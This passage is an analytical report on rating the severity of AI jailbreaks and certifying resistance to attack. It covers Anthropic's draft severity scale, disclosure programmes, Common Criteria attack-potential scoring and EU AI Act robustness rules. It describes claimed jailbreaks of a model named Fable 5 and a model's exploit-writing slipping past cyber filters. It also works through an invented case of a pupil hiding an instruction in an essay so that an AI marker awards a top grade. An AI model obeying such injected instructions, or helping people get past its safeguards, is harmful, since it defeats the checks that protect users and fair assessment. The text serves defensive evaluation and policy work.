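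Anthropic's baseline seems better for deciding whether to withdraw a single product, because withdrawing it removes only the last five flaws. But that baseline can hide a gradual increase. If each new model adds five flaws and then becomes part of the baseline, six releases add 30 without any one of them looking serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic belongs to, had already called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

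Anthropic's comparison also didn't rule out that the same technique might have unlocked harder tasks that only Fable 5 could do. Other models could match what the reporters had demonstrated, but a tester would have to try the technique on those harder tasks to find out. Fable 5's clean result in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* doesn't settle the question, because FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks.

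After the controls ended, Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's cyber filters use:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
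| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow |

Under these categories, finding the flaws in the Amazon demonstration looks low-risk, because weaker models could find them too. Writing the exploits is harder to dismiss as low-risk, since Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and makes no exception for exploits that other models can write. So if Resilient Cyber's account is right, the filters let through something Anthropic wants to block, even if the harm was small.

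Separately, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots of it apparently giving useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Anthropic's later draft defines jailbreaks more broadly, to include those that unblock only "minor undesirable behaviors". The broader definition is more useful because people can agree that a bypass happened while still disagreeing about how severe it was.

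### How Anthropic's scale works

A severity scale makes sense only if some jailbreaks will always get through. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by NIST's Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers therefore have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments which ones justify intervening.

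Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped with it. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and a scorer works out the level from four separate scores:

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
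|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Output that attackers can already get with existing tools |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two and takes little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | It is public, or nearly as easy to find as if it were | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

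The scorer rates capability gain first. If it is zero, the scorer records CJS-0 and stops, however famous or easy the jailbreak is. Otherwise, the scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. The developer may then raise that level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon, one that becomes worse when combined with others, and one that has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

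Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse. Capability gain depends on the hacking skill of the people an output helps, so an output that helps only novices scores lower than one that helps experts. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that produces excellent exploits but needs a very experienced prompter would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

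Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores is compatible with this if each extra point multiplies the risk by some factor *b*, because adding exponents is the same as multiplying:

$$b^{\,c+r+w+d}=b^{c}\times b^{r}\times b^{w}\times b^{d}$$

*c*, *r*, *w* and *d* are the scores for capability gain, breadth, weaponisation and discoverability. Adding them assumes that a point represents the same severity on every axis, and nobody knows whether that is true. A jailbreak that gives experts serious help but is known to one trusted person could get the same total as a public one that gives much less help, even though the public one needs an immediate fix and the other needs a careful fix and continued secrecy. The four scores are more informative than the level, so a developer should publish all of them.

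Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If someone used a jailbreak to find the same flaw today, the capability gain and the severity level would both be zero, because every scanner already detects it.

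### Two decades of scoring software flaws

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The two scales treat Log4Shell very differently. Its CVSS score stayed at 10 even after scanners could detect it, because CVSS rates the flaw itself rather than the help someone got in finding it.

CVSS gave software companies, security teams and regulators a common language, but Resilient Cyber argues that it is a poor guide to what to fix first. The standard score doesn't reflect whether criminals are using a flaw, whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet, or what the machine does. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Analysts also often give the same flaw different scores.

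Other systems fill some of these gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, an organisation using EPSS can cover the same risk as with CVSS while doing an eighth of the repair work. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a decision procedure called SSVC.

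A jailbreak scale also misses context. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot with the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. The agent could do more damage, but Anthropic's four axes don't include what the model has access to. A jailbreak version of EPSS would also help, but someone would first have to collect data on which jailbreaks attackers use, and companies share little of it.

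### The Frontier Model Forum's version

On 10 November 2026, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to three of Anthropic's axes. The proposal now comes from an industry body rather than the company whose model was at the centre of the dispute.

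The Forum's executive director listed six members in written testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to break on FAR.AI's leaderboard, is not on the list. Membership also doesn't show that a company has adopted severity scoring, whereas publishing scores for jailbreaks of its own models would.

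Resilient Cyber would rather have an independent standards group, such as the software-security non-profit OWASP, take over the work. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a score for AI vulnerabilities in general. The author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has a stake in this preference, but the argument is sound, because people will doubt a scale that the companies being assessed own and maintain.

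### Developers scoring their own failures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, make a similar complaint about scoring. Developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often with rules that outsiders can't see. One company may consider a finding minor when another gives it the top severity rating. Developers also have a reason to score severity low, because they like to advertise that their models survived outside testing.

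Anthropic's draft partly addresses this. The rules are public, and a developer can't lower a level after adding up the scores. But the developer still chooses the four scores, so a cautious reading of "capability gain" can still produce a lower level. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft and also want an appeal to an independent expert. Under their proposal, a developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. Gleave's FAR.AI tests models for developers and might get some of that work, but the appeal would still fix a real problem.

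Developers can also influence scores through the moving baseline. Two of the four models in Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, are its own. If a company's older models count as existing tools, releasing a capable model lowers the scores of later jailbreaks. A rival's model with weak safeguards has the same effect. It's unclear whether the baseline should also include what attackers can get from *jailbroken* rival models, which would lower scores much further.

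0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier formula from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, treats rivals the opposite way:

$$\text{score}=10\,(0.25\,V+0.15\,M+0.3\,R+0.3\,F)$$

*V* and *M* are the shares of tested companies and models that the jailbreak works on, *R* is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and *F* is the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with a fidelity of 80%, and scores 6.95. A jailbreak gets a higher score from 0DIN if it also works on a rival's model, whereas Anthropic's scale gives it a lower one if a rival's model can produce the same output.

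0DIN's formula is easier to repeat because most of its inputs are counts, but it leaves out how much the answers help an attacker beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that extracts harmless trivia from every model could get a high score. Anthropic's scale measures something closer to harm, but its scores shift as a result. That tradeoff is reasonable when a company is deciding how urgently to act, but "CJS-3" means little in a lasting record without the date and the list of models the scorer compared.

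### Nowhere safe to report

A jailbreak can't be scored if it is never reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, a researcher has to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has already fixed. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore not be free to warn the other companies.

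Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

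Legal fears may also keep companies quiet. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that a victim's lawyers could later use to show negligence. Researchers also worry, because looking for harmful outputs breaks most companies' usage policies, and legal protection for good-faith testing may not cover jailbreaks.

After the dispute, Anthropic opened a better channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks more openly than biology ones because of outside pressure rather than any difference in risk.

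Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing an unfixed jailbreak for weapons information could do real damage. The severity scale gives a technique zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That is fair as a measure of today's risk, but it means a non-disclosure agreement can lower a jailbreak's published severity without making the model any safer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and allow publication after a limited period. CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. It works only if AI companies cooperate.

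### Would two scorers agree?

Anthropic's draft contains worked examples but no trial in which separate teams scored the same jailbreaks. Such a trial would require few resources. Several teams, some independent of the developer, would score the same reports without seeing each other's scores.

Simple agreement would be a misleading result. Suppose two teams score 100 reports, and each rates 80 as minor and 20 as serious. They agree on 70, which sounds respectable. But two teams handing out those ratings at random would agree on 68 on average (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

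$$\kappa=\frac{0.70-0.68}{1-0.68}\approx 0.06$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the 35 reports that at least one team called serious, both teams called only five serious. A government relying on one team's ratings would have intervened in mostly different cases from one relying on the other's.

The organisers should also run the trial twice, once with a fixed list of comparison models and once with each team choosing its own. If agreement falls sharply in the second run, the teams interpret the jailbreaks the same way but disagree about which models to use as the baseline, as Anthropic and the Commerce Department apparently did.

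## Common Criteria and the EU AI Act: certifying resistance to attack

Security certifiers have long needed different teams to rate the same attack the same way. Many governments rely on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products such as smartcards and firewalls. Testing cannot show that a product has no weaknesses, so a Common Criteria evaluation specifies how capable an attacker the product should withstand. The EU's AI Act legally requires some AI systems to resist attack, but in mid-2026 the European standard meant to explain how to test for this was still a draft.

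### From security target to certificate

The developer first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it faces and the security requirements it should meet. Evaluators judge the product against that document, according to *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a guide from the evaluation laboratory atsec. A developer can therefore get an easy but uninformative certificate by writing a narrow security target. Buyers can prevent this by insisting that the product meet a protection profile, a set of requirements for a whole type of product.

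An accredited laboratory studies the design, checks the developer's tests and tries to break the product. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate for one version. The search for weaknesses has five levels, which come from the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the handbook for evaluators:

| Level | How the laboratory looks for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist |
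|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survey of public sources | Basic |
| 2 | Unstructured analysis, drawing on experience with similar products | Basic |
| 3 | Focused analysis of anything that causes concern | Enhanced-Basic |
| 4 | Methodical analysis, planned in advance | Moderate |
| 5 | Methodical analysis, planned in advance | High |

A certified product may have known weaknesses, called residual vulnerabilities, as long as exploiting them takes a more capable attacker than its level covers. Under *Scheme note 22 vulnerability assessment*, from Sweden's certification body FMV, laboratories need to report only those that the next category of attacker up could exploit. At level 2, for example, they report a weakness that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit, but can leave out one that takes a Moderate attacker.

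### Scoring an attack

"Basic" and "High" are ratings of attack potential, the effort and resources an attack requires. Unlike CVSS, which scores how severe a flaw is, attack potential doesn't measure the damage. Evaluators add up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
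| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity to access the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

A total of up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. A product fails level 3, for instance, if the laboratory finds a working attack that scores 13 or less. Common Criteria states that the points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

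As an illustration, take an invented AI system that marks school essays. A pupil wants to hide an instruction in an exam essay that makes the system award a top grade, which would be a prompt injection. Suppose the pupil is proficient at this, needs only public information and uses an ordinary laptop. The score then depends on where the pupil can practise:

| Factor | On a free practice version | In real exams, with other pupils' help | On a similar public model |
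|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ten days: 2 | A month: 4 | Two months: 7 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy, one real exam: 1 | Difficult, over 100 exam entries: 10 | Easy, one real exam: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 6, Basic | 17, Moderate | 11, Enhanced-Basic |

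While the practice version is online, the system fails every level. If the company takes that version down without changing the model, the easiest remaining route scores 11, so the system passes levels 1 and 2 but still fails level 3.

The points for knowledge are hard to reconcile with Kerckhoffs's principle. An attack that depends on a critical design secret gets 11 points for that alone, enough to lift it out of the Basic category. Common Criteria evaluators see design documents, so they can search for attacks as informed attackers would, but they still give credit for secrecy when they score what they find. If the secret leaks, the attack loses those points and the product may no longer deserve its certificate. An AI developer who relies on a hidden filter would run the same risk.

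The general table also treats finding an attack and using it as one effort. The smartcard industry scores the two phases separately and then adds the scores (Joint Interpretation Library, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*, 2020). In the smartcard scale in GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a long search adds at most 6 points for time, while slow exploitation can add 10. Separate scoring would suit jailbreaks, which may take weeks to find but seconds to reuse.

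### A fixed procedure with free testers

AI researchers have mostly had to choose between repeatable tests, such as the MLCommons benchmark, and adaptive ones, such as the attacks on twelve language-model defences. A Common Criteria evaluation normally includes both. The developer's own tests are repeatable because the developer documents the set-up, inputs, and expected and actual results of each one in enough detail for the laboratory to run it again.

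The evaluators then look for weaknesses, with no limits on the method of attack under Common Criteria: "if an attack is possible, then it is to be considered". At level 3, they may follow a hunch, for instance because an interface looks needlessly complicated. At levels 4 and 5, they must decide in advance which evidence they will examine and how. Two evaluators may take different steps, but they document their work and should reach the same conclusion about the product. When an attack works, the laboratory should be able to write a script for repeating it on another copy of the product.

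The results depend heavily on what the evaluators know. At levels 1 and 2, the handbook expects them to follow security bulletins and mailing lists, but not conference papers or university theses. AutoAttack and the adaptive attacks on language models appeared in papers, so an evaluator at those levels could miss them without breaking any rule. A scheme for AI would need to start at level 3 or expect evaluators at lower levels to read papers too.

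Evaluators also check for mistakes in how a product implements cryptographic algorithms, but not for weaknesses in the algorithms themselves. That is reasonable because cryptographers scrutinise the standard algorithms separately, but nobody does the equivalent for most AI models. A laboratory that assumed the model was sound and tested only the software around it would skip the part that adversarial examples and jailbreaks exploit.

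### Do laboratories agree?

There is little evidence that different laboratories reach the same verdict. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 15408-4:2023*, the Common Criteria standards let people compare independent evaluations. StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC 15408-4:2022 Part 4* describes a framework for writing "objective, repeatable and reproducible" evaluation methods. Both statements describe what the standards are meant to achieve, without measuring whether laboratories agree.

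Small differences in judgement can change a verdict. In the essay-marking example, a second laboratory might decide that practising on a public model requires an expert. The score would rise from 11 to 14, and the system would pass level 3. Such differences are likely because evaluators often estimate the difficulty of a full attack instead of carrying it out.

The smartcard industry has dealt with this by agreeing on more of the details. A presentation at the smartcard conference CARDIS (2012) listed choosing which attacks to try and interpreting the results among the most important work. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* suggests definitions of the five factors for another specialised technology. Evaluators of AI systems would need similar guidance, for example on whether a layman whose AI agent writes the attack counts as a layman or an expert. In the essay-marking example, that choice makes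 a difference of up to 6 points.

### Stress tests and penetration tests

A stress test puts a system under extreme conditions to see whether it still works properly. The Common Criteria handbook suggests filling a disk or an audit log, exceeding the maximum number of users and swamping a network with traffic. The essay-marking system might have a filter that checks each essay for hidden instructions. If the filter crashes in the rush before a deadline and the system marks the essays anyway, a pupil can get hidden instructions past it just by submitting during the rush.

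Stress tests are easy to repeat because the tester can specify all the conditions in advance. Passing one shows that the system copes with those conditions at the intensities tested, but it is weak evidence that the system would resist an attacker who looks for other conditions. A system that resists attacks can also still do badly in a stress test. Some image classifiers on RobustBench resisted deliberate pixel changes but did badly when tested in simulated heavy fog.

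Common Criteria evaluators list a system's potential weaknesses and then try to exploit them in a penetration test. As with attacks on AI models, a success proves that the weakness is real, but a failure may only mean that the testers weren't good enough.

The Common Criteria makes a failure to find attacks more informative by setting a standard for the search. A laboratory that finds nothing at level 5 should have considered attacks worth up to 24 points, but the certificate doesn't give the probability that the laboratory missed one.

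### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover uses such as grading pupils and some law enforcement. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

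The Act uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, in Article 15(5). Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. Article 15(5) doesn't mention jailbreaks or prompt injections, although both could count as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

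Article 15 contains no metric, test or pass mark for any of this. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until supporting standards were ready, or until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively at the latest. EU lawmakers negotiated the change during 2026, and the amended Act gives the dates in force.

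Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment and add the CE mark. The Act lets many providers do this assessment themselves, whereas the Common Criteria always requires an outside laboratory. Under Article 42, a system with a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. EUCC, the first scheme the EU adopted under its Cybersecurity Act, uses the Common Criteria.

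### The draft European standard

European standards should supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. Providers who follow an officially recognised standard benefit from a similar presumption that they comply. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, published the draft on attacks, prEN 18282, for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Companion drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and logging (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) also date from May.

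Under prEN 18282, a provider identifies the system's vulnerabilities and the threats to it, chooses protective measures and tests them. The testing part has headings for selecting relevant attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing, acceptance criteria and the events that trigger a new test. These are the right topics, and according to the official scope in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the standard is meant to provide "objective criteria" for decisions about technical measures.

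However, the draft has little room to set such criteria, including attack budgets, sample sizes and pass marks for different kinds of system. The part on testing takes up about four of its 55 pages, and the acceptance criteria share a page with red-team testing and other topics. Threats specific to generative AI, including language models, get about a page, half as much as data poisoning.

CEN and CENELEC are also trying to finish their AI standards faster. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they announced that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the consultation went well. Any comments from the consultation would then be addressed only in the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, the version that companies first use to show compliance could still contain a flaw that reviewers had already found.

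### Criticism of the law's vagueness

*Lost in Vagueness* argues that Article 15 leaves providers with little idea of what they must demonstrate. When the paper was written in 2025, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, which gave just an overview of methods for neural networks. The standard described a robust system as one that maintains its performance "under any circumstances", which no system could do. Providers usually have to pay to read such standards. For example, DIN sells the draft of prEN 18282 from €149.80.

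The paper recommends that a provider specify both what must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. For a video filter that protects children, letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one. A shop might have the opposite priority and let its shoplifting detector miss some thieves in order to raise fewer false alarms. The two systems would need different measures of performance even if they faced the same changes to the image.

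As a remedy, the paper proposes general standards for principles and terminology, and more specific ones for each sector. It also proposes a repository of benchmarks and good practice that people could update faster than a formal standard. Providers could suggest new methods and share what they learn, including in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under a regulator's supervision.

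Sector standards would help, because the relevant attacks on an essay marker and a medical scanner have little in common. The repository would keep tests current, but some of its tests would have to be private, as in the MLCommons benchmark, or testers would also have to devise their own attacks, as Common Criteria evaluators do.

Some vagueness is useful in the law itself. Requiring image classifiers to withstand changes of 8/255 per pixel would have written one research convention into the Act without covering chatbots.

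### Requirements for a robustness audit

In their October 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues asked what a robustness audit of any system should include. They drew 43 requirements from studies they found by screening 2,890 records from academic databases and Google Scholar. In July and August they invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate the requirements. They received 143 responses and excluded 15 as inconsistent or meaningless.

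At least 72% of the respondents supported each requirement. The most popular, at 88%, was that audit tools should work with the system's existing infrastructure. Independent review had 76% support, with another 20% neutral, which is low for a requirement that is nearly essential to certification.

Many respondents wanted common terms and measures but freedom to choose the tests. Some also wanted lighter audits for low-risk systems. Two respondents pointed out a gap, which led to the 44th requirement, that an audit should cover models, data and services from other companies. This requirement would matter for the essay marker if its developer rented a language model that the auditor couldn't inspect. The auditor would then have to explain how the lack of access limits the audit's conclusion.

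About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, another 41% had one to three years, and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. More than half were aged 18 to 24. The literature search required terms such as "practitioner" and "interview", so it probably missed many technical papers on attacks. Respondents could also easily agree that an audit should check data quality or document its findings, so the high ratings are weak evidence for the list.

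Nobody has tested whether two auditors using the list would agree. Owotogbe and colleagues measured how well two researchers agreed on which papers to include, and found a kappa of 0.88 for titles and abstracts and 0.74 for full texts. They suggest a similar trial in which several auditors assess the same system.

Standards bodies have been advised to set common rules for supporting a robustness claim instead of requiring a single test or threshold. The Common Criteria already works roughly this way, and it also rates the attacker's strength on a scale. Regulators could use such a scale to interpret the "appropriate" level of robustness required by Article 15 of the EU AI Act. For example, they might require resistance to an Enhanced-Basic attacker for one use and to a High attacker for another.

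### Where the comparison with security products breaks down

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product, which suits smartcards because they rarely get updates. GlobalPlatform notes that connected devices get regular patches and lists software-only evaluation as an open question. Hosted AI models are even harder to certify this way, since their developers may change them without notice.

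Gariel and colleagues, who work on aircraft certification, avoid the problem by requiring the trained model to stay fixed in use. Apart from the input, its answers then depend only on the training code, the starting parameters, the training data and the code that runs it, all of which a developer can freeze and record. If the developer retrains the model, much of the old evidence may no longer apply, because retraining can change parameters throughout the network. With an ordinary software patch, an engineer can often work out which functions are affected.

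Respondents in the audit study suggested reassessing a system only after important changes. But a small update may greatly affect robustness, and nobody can be sure without testing. A laboratory could rerun its saved attack scripts after every update, which would quickly reveal old weaknesses that had returned. Because the scripts would be a fixed set of attacks, however, their failure to break the new version would be weak evidence that it is safe.

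The lack of an exact specification is a deeper problem. Gariel and colleagues explain that the usual standard for aircraft software requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement, and every requirement to code. This is impossible for a neural network, whose behaviour comes mostly from its parameters. Developers can still set requirements for the network's results, such as a maximum rate of missed aircraft, with a stricter limit when another aircraft is close. Ideally, an independent party would collect the images for the final test.

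Such requirements suit weather and lighting, because testers can estimate how often each condition occurs, but an attacker can choose the worst condition every time. Some requirements for AI systems are still precise enough for a security target. For example, a tester can check "A hidden instruction must not change the grade" by having the system mark an essay with and without the instruction. "The chatbot must not give harmful help" is much harder to check, because judges disagree about what counts as harmful.

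AI systems also fail only some of the time. Common Criteria evaluators can account for chance when they can calculate it. A thief with three tries at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. No such formula exists for the essay marker, because the chance of success depends on the wording of the hidden instruction, and an attacker can learn from failed attempts.

The attack-potential table has no points for reliability either. Suppose the pupil's injection works in one exam out of 20. It would probably fail for any one pupil, but if 1,000 pupils copied it, about 50 would get grades they didn't earn. An evaluator would need to report the success rate and the number of tries alongside the attack-potential score.
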